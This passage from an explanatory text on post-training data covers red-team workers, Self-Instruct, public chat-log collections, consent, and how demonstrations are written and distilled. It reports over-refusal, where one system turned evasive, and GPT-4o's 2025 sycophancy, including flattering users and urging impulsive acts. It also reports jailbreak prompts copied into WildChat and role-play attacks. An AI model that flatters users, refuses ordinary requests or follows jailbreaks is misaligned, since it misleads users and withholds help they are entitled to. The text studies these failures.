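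The workers also missed some kinds of attack. None asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. They also did not find an attack that Anthropic's own staff found, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character and it produces offensive text. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and they remain unsure how much guidance is best. Some workers asked how to make bombs or drugs, but Anthropic did not know whether these workers had the expertise to judge how dangerous the replies were.

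Attacks alone make poor training data, because a model can avoid every harmful reply by refusing every request. Ganguli and colleagues saw signs of this in one of their systems, which wrote 16 replies and showed workers only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. This system was the hardest to attack, but its replies tended to be evasive. To counter this problem, Anthropic collected separate comparisons about helpfulness and trained the reward model on both kinds of comparison.

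Developers also add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If every training prompt containing the word "kill" is harmful and the model learns to refuse them all, it may also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen computer process. If the training set also includes the programmer's question with a helpful answer, the word no longer predicts a refusal, and the model has to use the rest of the request to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ordinary prompts are less effective for this because few of them contain the alarming words.

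### Multiplying a few prompts with a model

Writing tens of thousands of prompts by hand takes a large company or thousands of volunteers. *Self-Instruct*, the method with which Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 generate its own instructions, needs only 175. The researchers and their lab colleagues at the University of Washington wrote these seed tasks without consulting existing datasets, each with one worked example. They put the seeds into a pool, and a program then repeats four steps:

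1. **Write instructions.** The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continues with new ones. Here the base model's habit of answering an instruction with more instructions is useful.
2. **Sort them.** GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, with 31 of the seed instructions as examples.
3. **Add an input and an output.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. For classification it starts with the possible labels and writes an input to fit each one. Otherwise it favours one label: when it had to invent sentences for a grammar check, for instance, most were already correct.
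4. **Filter.** The program discards instructions that resemble one already in the pool, mention things a text model cannot handle, such as images, or are too long or too short. It also removes examples whose output merely repeats the input, and examples that give different outputs for the same input.

The program measures resemblance with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order (with gaps allowed). If that sequence has LCS(*a*, *b*) words and the texts have |*a*| and |*b*| words, the usual form of the score is:

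$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a, b) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(a, b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Take an invented example in which the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea":

| New instruction | Shared words in order | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the moon | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 | Rejected |
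| Compose some verses on the ocean | 1 | 2/13 = 0.15 | Accepted |

The second instruction is much the same request as the one in the pool, but the filter lets it through because it compares only the wording. The filter is good at catching instructions built from the same template, but it often misses paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues used the 175 seeds to obtain 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. They identified the main verb and its object in about half of the instructions. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the set, which suggests the instructions were fairly varied. The instructions averaged 16 words.

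To estimate the error rate, one of the researchers checked 200 examples:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

Nearly half of the examples therefore had some fault, most often in the answer. These figures are approximate because one person, who had also helped design the method, judged a sample of 200. Wang and colleagues argue that faulty examples can still be useful for training because most have the right format or are partly correct.

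Later projects kept the method and used better models. According to NLP News, Stanford's Alpaca project produced 52,000 examples with a newer OpenAI model for less than $500. Evol-Instruct started from the Alpaca data and had ChatGPT rewrite the instructions, either to make them more complex or to create new, more specialised ones. This addresses the complaint that such prompts are too easy. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used the original 175 seeds, which came from one university lab in 2022, to generate data with Llama 2 and Mistral models.

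Persona-based generation is another way to vary the starting point. For the open Tülu 3 collection, a model was given a short description of an imaginary person with each request for a prompt. A beekeeper who sells honey at a weekend market, for example, might lead to a problem about jars, prices and the rent for a stall. A long list of personas moves the model away from the subjects it writes about most often, without requiring more handwritten seeds. But a persona may change only the setting. A beekeeper's problem and a baker's can require the same multiplication, so a set with thousands of personas may contain far fewer kinds of task.

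By 2026, the instructions for writing prompts may go to a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) prints the instructions its researchers gave to a model that writes training examples. Before it starts, the model has to plan how the examples will differ in topic, length, tone and structure. The instructions forbid paraphrases and fixed templates, and require each prompt to read like a message somebody would really send to an assistant. These rules target the same faults that organisers found in the work of employees, volunteers and crowd workers.

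### Tasks from specialists

A model learns little from a prompt it already answers well, so simple prompts have become much less useful as models have improved. Developers now also hire specialists, such as lawyers and engineers, to write tasks that current models fail. The specialist tries a draft on a recent model and revises it until the model gets it wrong. But a model can also fail because the task is ambiguous or the expected answer is wrong, and a specialist who aims only to make the model fail may write such tasks by accident. A second specialist can catch many of these flawed tasks by attempting them without seeing the expected answer.

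This work requires a fuller briefing than Databricks gave its employees. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide from a company that recruits specialists for AI training, recommends a single document that organisers update throughout the project. The document usually includes background, task guidelines, answers to common questions, a style guide, examples and a grading rubric.

Specialists can also build tasks from the files they use at work. A real spreadsheet may have missing values, inconsistent labels and notes that only make sense to colleagues, and somebody inventing a spreadsheet is unlikely to include all of these. But the file often belongs to an employer or a client, who may not have agreed to its use as training data. Deleting the names is not always enough, since the prices in a contract or the measurements in a design can also be confidential. The specialist can instead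 write a fictional file with the same structure, which protects the owner but loses some of the disorder that made the original useful.

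## Prompts and ratings taken from real users

People who use a chatbot usually want the answer, so their messages don't have the main weakness of prompts written to order. Researchers without their own customers have collected conversations that people posted online, or offered the public free use of a chatbot in exchange for the logs. Both methods produce realistic requests, but the requests come from an unusual group of people and are mixed with private details, spam and many near-duplicates.

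### Where the open collections come from

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. In March 2023 the Vicuna Team (2023), a group from several universities, downloaded about 70,000 of these conversations to train a chatbot, Vicuna. They filtered out some inappropriate or low-quality conversations and cut long ones into pieces that fitted the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. Training the larger version cost about $300.

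Members of the same group then opened a free website with 25 models, including Vicuna. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations collected there between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two in Chatbot Arena, and a public ranking of the models kept them coming back. Nearly half of the conversations are with one version of Vicuna, because the site offered Vicuna by default. Its answers were often weak, and Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts and having better models answer them.

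For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues paid for access to OpenAI's models and let anyone use them for free on Hugging Face's website. The first edition covers April 2023 to April 2024, though GPT-4 was unavailable for several months because money ran short. The service kept running, and a larger edition, WildChat-4.8M, extends to the end of July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that the standard version of WildChat-4.8M omits 1.54 million toxic conversations, leaving 3.2 million.

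For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) returned to using conversations that users had made public themselves. They searched the Internet Archive for web addresses in the format that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity use for shared conversations.

| Collection | Source | Conversations | Users | Mean turns | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Posted by users | 94,145 | Unknown | 3.5 | 41 |
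| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free website, 25 models | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 2.0 | 65 |
| WildChat, first edition | Free access to OpenAI models | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | 2.5 | 68 |
| WildChat-4.8M, without toxic conversations | Free access to OpenAI models | 3,199,860 | 1,833,730 | 1.6 | 76 |
| ShareChat | Shared links, five chatbots | 142,808 | Unknown | 4.6 | 95 |

The user counts are counts of IP addresses. One person may have several addresses, and an office may share one. The language counts depend on the language-detection software. Zheng and colleagues detected 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whereas Zhao and colleagues found 65 in the same data.

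### Consent and private information

WildChat's users gave the clearest consent. They accepted a form about data collection and then a second message, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Visitors to the LMSYS website agreed through its terms of use. People who post a conversation on ShareGPT or share a link to one have made it public, but probably for other people to read and not as training data. Ettinger and colleagues removed ShareGPT prompts from one of the collections used for Olmo 3 because of their "questionable provenance".

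Yan and colleagues see an advantage in conversations that users shared by link after writing them. People who know that researchers will read their messages may behave better than usual, whereas ShareChat's users wrote theirs before deciding to share them. But their consent to research is weaker for the same reason, and the dataset includes only conversations they chose to share.

Researchers try to remove personal data before release. Zheng and colleagues dropped whole conversations that contained it. Zhao and colleagues used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. They list ten languages in which they did this, while WildChat contains 68. Such software can miss details such as a job, town and illness that together identify someone without a name. Zhao and colleagues also replaced each IP address with a code that stays the same across conversations,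 so a researcher can still link several conversations to one user. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which searches WildChat for personal disclosures, warns that the way WildChat collects its data may encourage people to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks.

A company with its own chatbot has far more conversations and writes its own terms. In 2025, OpenAI trained on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and by default it did not train on data from its business products or API. If a user who had opted out gave an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI could still train on that conversation. Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it asked users of its personal plans to choose whether to allow it. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days otherwise. The change did not apply to business customers. Including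 everyone who does not object gives a company a broader sample than a volunteer scheme such as WildChat, but the consent is weaker.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template, from July 2025, includes a question on whether they trained on users' interactions with the model or with their other services. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to describe their training datasets and state whether these include personal information. Neither law requires companies to publish the conversations, so outsiders may learn that a company trained on chats but not what users asked.

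### What real users ask for

Zhao and colleagues compared several collections with two sets that people wrote to order, Dolly and OpenAssistant:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Mean tokens per user message | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 110 | 0.00% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who posted chats | 94 | 0.16% |
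| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free website | 70 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 296 | 6.05% |

WildChat's messages vary greatly in length, which suggests that a minority of users raised the average by pasting in long texts. Its toxic messages are mostly sexual. ShareGPT's conversations also come from real users, but it has a lower rate of toxic messages than OpenAssistant, presumably because few people post conversations that embarrass them.

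Many of the toxic requests are also word-for-word copies of jailbreaks that users found online. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. One of them appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users.

Real requests can also be unclear in ways that a hired writer would seldom imitate. One WildChat user typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without saying what they wanted to know. Other users switch languages in the middle of a message or move to an unrelated subject. One conversation moves from whether a Chinese phrase is a compliment to the equation of a circle.

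The mix of tasks depends heavily on where the users came from. In a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations, 61.9% began with a request for writing help and 6.7% with a request about code. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by similarity and found that most concerned coding and software. They describe their users as mainly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) likewise treats these conversations as test sessions, in which people tend to begin with adversarial or explicit prompts.

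Even the share of coding requests depends on how they are defined. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) counts every conversation in which the chatbot wrote code, which comes to 18.4% of the larger WildChat edition.

Different products also attract different requests. Yan and colleagues classify 63.3% of requests to Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, as seeking information, compared with 34.2% for ChatGPT. A developer who trained a general assistant on Perplexity's logs would therefore have few examples of writing tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that comparisons between ShareChat and WildChat also reflect differences in collection method, country and model version.

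Zhao and colleagues tested whether real prompts cover the same range as invented ones. They trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on the opening prompts of each dataset and measured how well it predicted those of the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted the OpenAssistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any copy except the one trained on the dataset being predicted, and it came close to the best score on Dolly. WildChat is much larger than the other datasets in this test, which may explain part of its advantage.

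### From a log to a set of training prompts

A raw log contains far fewer distinct requests than conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports how much of WildChat-4.8M remained after each cleaning step. The goal was to train models that imitate users, but developers of assistants face the same repetition.

| Step | Conversations left |
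|---|---|
| Start, without the toxic conversations | 3,199,860 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 2,869,082 |
| Remove those already in the first edition | 2,110,103 |
| Keep only English | 1,016,665 |
| Remove those with often repeated seven-word sequences | 247,830 |

The last step removed three quarters of the English conversations. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) identifies two large blocks of repeated text. One consists of variations on a viral 2023 method for getting ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The other has more than 200,000 transcripts involving "Blockman", which the researchers think came from someone running an automated agent on the free service. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of them.

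Filtering by repeated phrases can remove good prompts. The seven words "I want you to act as a" could begin a prompt for a travel guide, a job interviewer or a chess opponent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses a more careful rule, which removes a conversation only if its first seven words open at least 50 conversations and its first twelve open at least 15. The travel guide and chess opponent prompts would normally differ by the twelfth word, so both could stay.

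Ettinger and colleagues filtered WildChat for Olmo 3's SFT set, starting with 57,407 prompts that the Tülu 3 project had already selected and 74,997 new ones. Removing conversations tagged as unsafe cut the Tülu 3 selection by 14.6% and the new one by 48.1%. The other filters in this count each removed about 3% or less. They removed conversations with faults such as empty or unfinished answers, heavy repetition, or answers containing many Chinese characters, and conversations that mentioned other companies' models. This left 45,917 of the Tülu 3 prompts and 36,417 of the new ones. For dangerous requests, Ettinger and colleagues used prompts from separate safety datasets.

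They also sorted the prompts by topic, using categories that OpenAI had developed for ChatGPT queries. They removed or reduced topics that did not suit their model, such as requests for images, which a text model cannot generate, and excess simple greetings. They report that the model behaved better on a small set of their own test questions, but they give no score for this step. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the model DeepSeek R1 then wrote new answers to the users' chat prompts, replacing the original chatbot's answers.

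The set for RL had a more peculiar problem. In an intermediate collection of 57,819 general prompts, Ettinger and colleagues counted the names of fictional characters:

| Character | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Natsuki | 1,284 |
| Monika | 1,243 |
| Sayori | 1,076 |
| Yuri | 957 |
| Sakura | 453 |
| MC | 424 |
| Any other | 60 or fewer |

The top four are characters in the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* links conversations that mention any of the four to one prolific user and removes all of those conversations. Ettinger and colleagues instead kept at most ten prompts mentioning any one character. Without a limit, the training data would have contained far more of one person's fan fiction than of most other kinds of request.

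A limit per user, like the one OpenAI applied to its Playground prompts, would address the cause more directly. But WildChat identifies users only by their coded internet addresses, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats results based on these with caution. It removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations. A limit on character names needs no information about users, but it works only for repetition that somebody has noticed.

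Developers end up using only a small sample of these conversations. The RL set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 contains 7,129 prompts from WildChat-4.8M, about one for every 450 conversations in the standard version of that dataset.

Prompts can also be sampled by difficulty. To find questions for a benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate Chatbot Arena prompts from 1 to 10 by how well they would test a model. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in 52% of users' votes on 50 prompts rated above 8, but in only 22% on 50 prompts rated below 2. This suggests that many ordinary requests are too simple to show a strong model's advantage.

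### How well chat logs work as training data

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the raw conversations collected for WildChat up to July 2023. The model scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations graded by GPT-4. Vicuna, trained on ShareGPT, scored 6.13, and Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which was also trained with RL, scored 6.26. In direct comparisons with Vicuna, the WildChat model won 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest.

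Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training a model on 45,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which OpenAI's or Anthropic's models gave the answers. The model scored 6.03 on MT-Bench after training on only 33 million tokens, compared with 6.17 for a newer Vicuna trained on 370 million. They warn that the conversations may contain MT-Bench questions, which would raise the score.

These results show that chat logs can produce a useful assistant with little cleaning. They do not show how much of the benefit came from real users' prompts, because the logs also contain answers from models much stronger than Llama 2. A fair test would have the same model answer equal numbers of real and invented prompts, then train on each set separately. (The section on mixing prompts covers what chat logs add to a larger collection.)

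### Users as judges

Users can also supply the labels. In Chatbot Arena's battle mode, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The vote has the same form as an annotator's comparison, but the judge is the person who asked the question and knows what they wanted. An early public set has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. The conversations average 1.2 turns, so the votes mostly concern a model's first reply.

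Zheng and colleagues left the votes out of LMSYS-Chat-1M so they could check their quality first, but they did train one model on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes. It scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, below the 6.03 of the model trained on OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers. They attribute the lower score to the quality of the open models' answers. A vote shows only that one answer was better than another, and both may be poor, so it is risky to train a model to imitate the winner. The model also had little more than half as much training text as the other one, so the experiment is a weak test of the votes.

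A user who presses ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button rates one answer without seeing an alternative and need not give a reason. Many users never press either button, and those who do may differ from the rest. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, or only that it was pleasant to read.

OpenAI found out how much this can matter in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

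The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in RL. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

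An invented example shows how an extra signal can reverse a preference. Suppose training combines a main score and a score from users' ratings, with weight *w* on the ratings:

$$R = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{users}}$$

A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
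|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once the weight on users' ratings passes one third, RL favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher. OpenAI has published neither its actual weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so its explanation is an informed judgment about one of several possible causes. OpenAI also says that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases.

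OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that users liked.

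OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was not good enough, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials went well. It still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

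## Demonstrations: who writes the answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a good answer to each prompt for the model to imitate. A person can write the answer from scratch or edit a model's draft. People or a reward model can pick the best of several answers sampled from a model, or a stronger model can write the answer. Annotators wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, but developers have since handed most of this work to models.

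### Answers written by people

Meta started with public instruction datasets for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many of them lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. Meta set aside millions of public examples and used several thousand from annotators at outside vendors instead, which notably improved its results. The annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. One asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements and wrote a rhyme with a line for each. Another wrote a request for a brutal, sweary roast and a polite refusal. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that "highly skilled content managers" reviewed the annotations by hand and approved the ones to use.

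Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 because its researchers found that tens of thousands were enough for good results. They also compared 180 of the annotators' answers with answers sampled from the model trained on such data, and the model's were often about as good. Meta therefore moved its annotators towards comparisons, and collected 1.4 million of them. The check supports that choice, but it doesn't show how close the two kinds of answer were in quality, because the sample was small and Meta published no score.

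Meta also argues more generally that a model trained by imitation copies careless answers along with good ones, as Stiennon and colleagues had noted, and at best writes as well as the most skilled annotator. Comparisons avoid this limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Meta adds that models trained on data from different vendors differed markedly, so a developer cannot assume that paid annotators write good answers.

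Handwritten answers are expensive, although Meta did not say what it paid for them. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* estimates that the comparisons cost about $8 million, or less than $6 each, but an answer usually takes longer to write than to judge. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) attributes much of the cost of handmade data to the range of subjects, since each needs its own experts. Some answers are also too tedious to write. Meta later relied mainly on models for questions about very long documents because having people read the documents was impractical.

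People are still useful for demonstrating behaviour that the developer has to decide on, such as when to refuse. They can also teach a model a narrow skill with few examples. Meta collected 1,000 demonstrations tied to particular dates, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, and Llama 2 learned to take the date of a question into account.

### Selecting and editing a model's answers

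By Llama 3, models wrote most of Meta's post-training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, in which the latest models produced answers for the next round. Annotators still wrote prompts, but Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from its best current model and kept the one its reward model scored highest, a method called rejection sampling. Human annotators supplied only 2.4% of the multilingual demonstrations.

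Selection can produce a training set that is better than the model's typical answer. If each sample has a probability *p* of being good, and the samples are independent, the probability that at least one of *K* samples is good is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

| Chance that one sample is good | Best of 10 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

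These figures assume a perfect judge. Selection works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time, and it cannot supply an answer the model never produces. The main expense is computing, because the developer generates 10 to 30 answers and keeps only one.

Reward model scores are also imperfect. Meta scored examples with its reward model and also prompted Llama 3 to rate them. The two scores often disagreed, and Meta kept examples that received a high score from either. For languages other than English, it first checked that each answer matched the language and script of the prompt, so that a Hindi question typed in Latin letters would not get an answer in Devanagari.

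Repeated selection can also spread unwanted habits. In the early rounds, Meta's data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. Meta wrote rules to remove or change the faulty examples, and limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry".

Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score code answers for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with a perfect score. This strict filter made the next models do worse on tests, mainly because it removed many of the hardest prompts, whose answers were the most likely to contain a fault. Meta fixed this by revising the answers to some of these prompts until they passed.

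Having people edit a model's answers combines the model's speed with human judgment. After annotators chose the better of two answers, Meta encouraged them to improve it, either by changing the text themselves or by giving the model feedback and asking for a new version. In the preference data, the edited answer ranks first, the chosen answer second, and the rejected answer third.

Meta also had annotators edit dialogues in which Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine. At each step, they chose between two messages from the model or, if both had serious faults, corrected one. The model continued from the chosen or corrected message, so a mistake did not affect later steps. Meta first trained the model on machine-written examples of tool use so that annotators had less to correct.

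*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a project that divided the work similarly. Its teams accepted or rejected models' answers, and when a prompt had one of each, the two answers formed a preference pair. Other team members reviewed the curated answers, and a Gemma model rated their clarity and completeness to find any that needed another review.

Editing a draft takes less work than writing an answer from scratch only when the draft is nearly right. It also makes the final answer depend on the draft, because editors correct the faults they notice and tend to leave the rest alone.

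### Answers from a stronger model

Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, called distillation, is the cheapest way to get answers that the weaker model could not have produced itself. Stanford's Alpaca project used an OpenAI model to generate examples for about a cent each. Companies also distil their own models. Meta, for example, did rejection sampling only with the largest Llama 2 and trained the smaller versions on the selected answers.

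How much a model gains from training on another model's answers depends on how much more capable the other model is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly at programming when a larger model wrote their training data. Training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on its own answers did not help and sometimes made it worse.

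Meta dealt with this by running the code. Llama 3 wrote a programming problem based on a random piece of code, then a solution and a set of tests. If the solution failed, Meta gave the model the error message, and the model could change either the solution or the tests. Only dialogues that passed every check, about a million in total, went into the training set. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them. Because the model also wrote the tests, a wrong solution could still pass a wrong test.

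Opinions differ on how good machine-written answers are. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey, rates handmade data as high quality and warns that distilled data can amplify the teacher's biases and usually needs human editing. Interconnects' *frontier model post training*, written after Llama 3.1, describes a new standard recipe based partly on the assumption that machine-written data can be better than human data, especially for demonstrations of difficult tasks. The two views partly concern different tasks. A strong model may solve a hard mathematics problem more reliably than most annotators, but it has no special authority on how an assistant should handle a sensitive request.

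### How Olmo 3 got its reasoning demonstrations

Olmo 3 Think is the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. Each of its demonstrations therefore contains a trace, which is a long passage of working, followed by the final answer. Few people write out their working at such length, and Ettinger and colleagues obtained nearly all of it from two models with public weights, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They built the dataset in five steps:

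1. **Collect prompts.** Most came from other open collections, including mathematics problems from OpenThoughts3 and safety prompts from Tülu 3. Others were requests with precise conditions, many of them written around imaginary personas.
2. **Obtain traces.** The OpenThoughts3 problems already had traces by QwQ-32B, but some broke off at the limit of 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B answered these problems again with a limit of 32,000. It also answered the programming problems and the requests with precise conditions, while DeepSeek R1 answered the chat, safety and multilingual prompts.
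3. **Remove wrong or incomplete answers.** For a large set of Python problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions each, and the researchers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. Verifiers checked each answer to a request with precise conditions. Answers that were still unfinished on the second attempt were dropped.
4. **Filter the rest.** The researchers ran the filters already described for WildChat, including the one for other developers' names, on the rest of the data too. They also removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, mentions of a model's cutoff date, or traces that reflected Chinese political values.
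5. **Add an identity.** A set of 290 prompts concerns Olmo itself, presumably so that the model can say what it is after the removal of other developers' names.

The mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model has 2,268,468 examples:

| Source of the prompts | Examples | Share | Main writer of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3 mathematics | 752,997 | 33.2% | QwQ-32B |
| Python algorithms | 466,677 | 20.6% | QwQ-32B |
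| Requests with precise conditions | 358,915 | 15.8% | QwQ-32B |
| Other mathematics and code | 218,346 | 9.6% | Various models |
| WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya | 188,451 | 8.3% | DeepSeek R1 |
| OpenThoughts3 science and code | 188,169 | 8.3% | QwQ-32B |
| Safety collections | 89,642 | 4.0% | DeepSeek R1 |
| Tables and Olmo's identity | 5,271 | 0.2% | DeepSeek R1 (tables) |

WildChat's users and the volunteers of OpenAssistant and Aya therefore supplied about 8% of the prompts and none of the answers.

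The number of examples also overstates the number of tasks. OpenThoughts3 has 16 answers to each mathematics problem, so its 752,997 examples cover about 47,000 problems. Several solutions to one problem can show the model different ways to solve it, but they add no new subject matter.

The checks are strictest where a program can do them. Ettinger and colleagues describe testing whether code is correct and whether answers meet precise conditions, but for the OpenThoughts3 mathematics they mention only removing unfinished answers. Chat answers have no correct result to be compared with, so DeepSeek R1's errors could remain in the data unless a general filter caught them.

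The name filter also missed some answers in which the assistant identified itself as another model. The researchers removed more of these answers and some irrelevant prompts before training the 32-billion-parameter model, leaving 2,253,916 examples in the mixture. Without such a filter, a model trained on DeepSeek's answers could tell its users that DeepSeek had made it.

Distillation also has a limit. Further SFT on traces from a newer Qwen model made Olmo 3 worse (the section on ranked comparisons explains what the researchers did instead).

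### Human answers compared with model answers

*The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) compares the two in a project on clarifying what citizens wrote in public consultations. A language model judged 348 rewritten passages. It preferred the version by small fine-tuned models in 194 cases and the annotators' version in 111, with 43 draws. The annotators had usually edited another model's draft, and that model tended to rephrase and over-analyse. The small models stayed closer to the original meaning while still correcting mistakes. The result is therefore weaker evidence about human writing than about edited drafts, which had kept some of the first model's faults. The judging model may also have favoured text like its own.

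*Shape of Thought* (2025) compares training on human-written reasoning that people had carefully verified with training on reasoning written by a model. The model-written reasoning led to higher accuracy, sometimes even when every final answer in the training data was wrong. The researchers attribute this to its style, which is closer to what the trained model would produce anyway. To test this, they paraphrased the human solutions to bring them closer to the model's style, and the results improved. Since a paraphrase keeps the content, at least part of the disadvantage of the human solutions came from their form.

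A teacher model's similarity to the student can matter more than its ability. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models trained on their own traces did markedly better than models trained on traces from the stronger DeepSeek R1. The researchers explain that a different model's notation and level of detail force the student to learn a new style and a new skill at once.

Some of the models in *Hint Tuning* had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1, so they had good traces of their own to build on. This may explain the apparent conflict with Meta's failure to improve its largest Llama 3 by training it on its own answers, and with Olmo 3's reliance on other models. A base model has few good traces and needs a teacher first. Llama 3's own answers became useful once Meta ran the code to separate good solutions from bad ones.

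It is less clear whether the reasoning in a demonstration has to be correct. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired correct final answers with either correct or deliberately incorrect reasoning traces. On one task, the incorrect traces produced the best final answers, and on two other datasets the final answers were about equally good. The researchers suggest that the models learned the structure of the traces and ignored their meaning. However, models trained on correct traces were better at the intermediate steps, which matters if users will read them.

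Text that people find hard to follow can still be good training data. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that models trained on DeepSeek R1's long, meandering traces were the most accurate, although people rated those traces the least interpretable. Most of this evidence comes from problems with a single correct result, so it does not show that a model's answers are better training data for advice, stories or essays.

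### Facts the model does not know

A correct demonstration can still do harm if it states a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining. A common explanation is that the model learns to answer confidently whether or not it has any basis for the answer.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and factual questions based on Wikidata. They first had to find out what the base model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, recording the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. This gave four categories:

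- **Highly known:** the most likely answer is always correct, as for who founded Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes).
- **Maybe known:** the most likely answer is sometimes correct, as for the capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda).
- **Weakly known:** only the random samples are ever correct.
- **Unknown:** the model never gives the correct answer.

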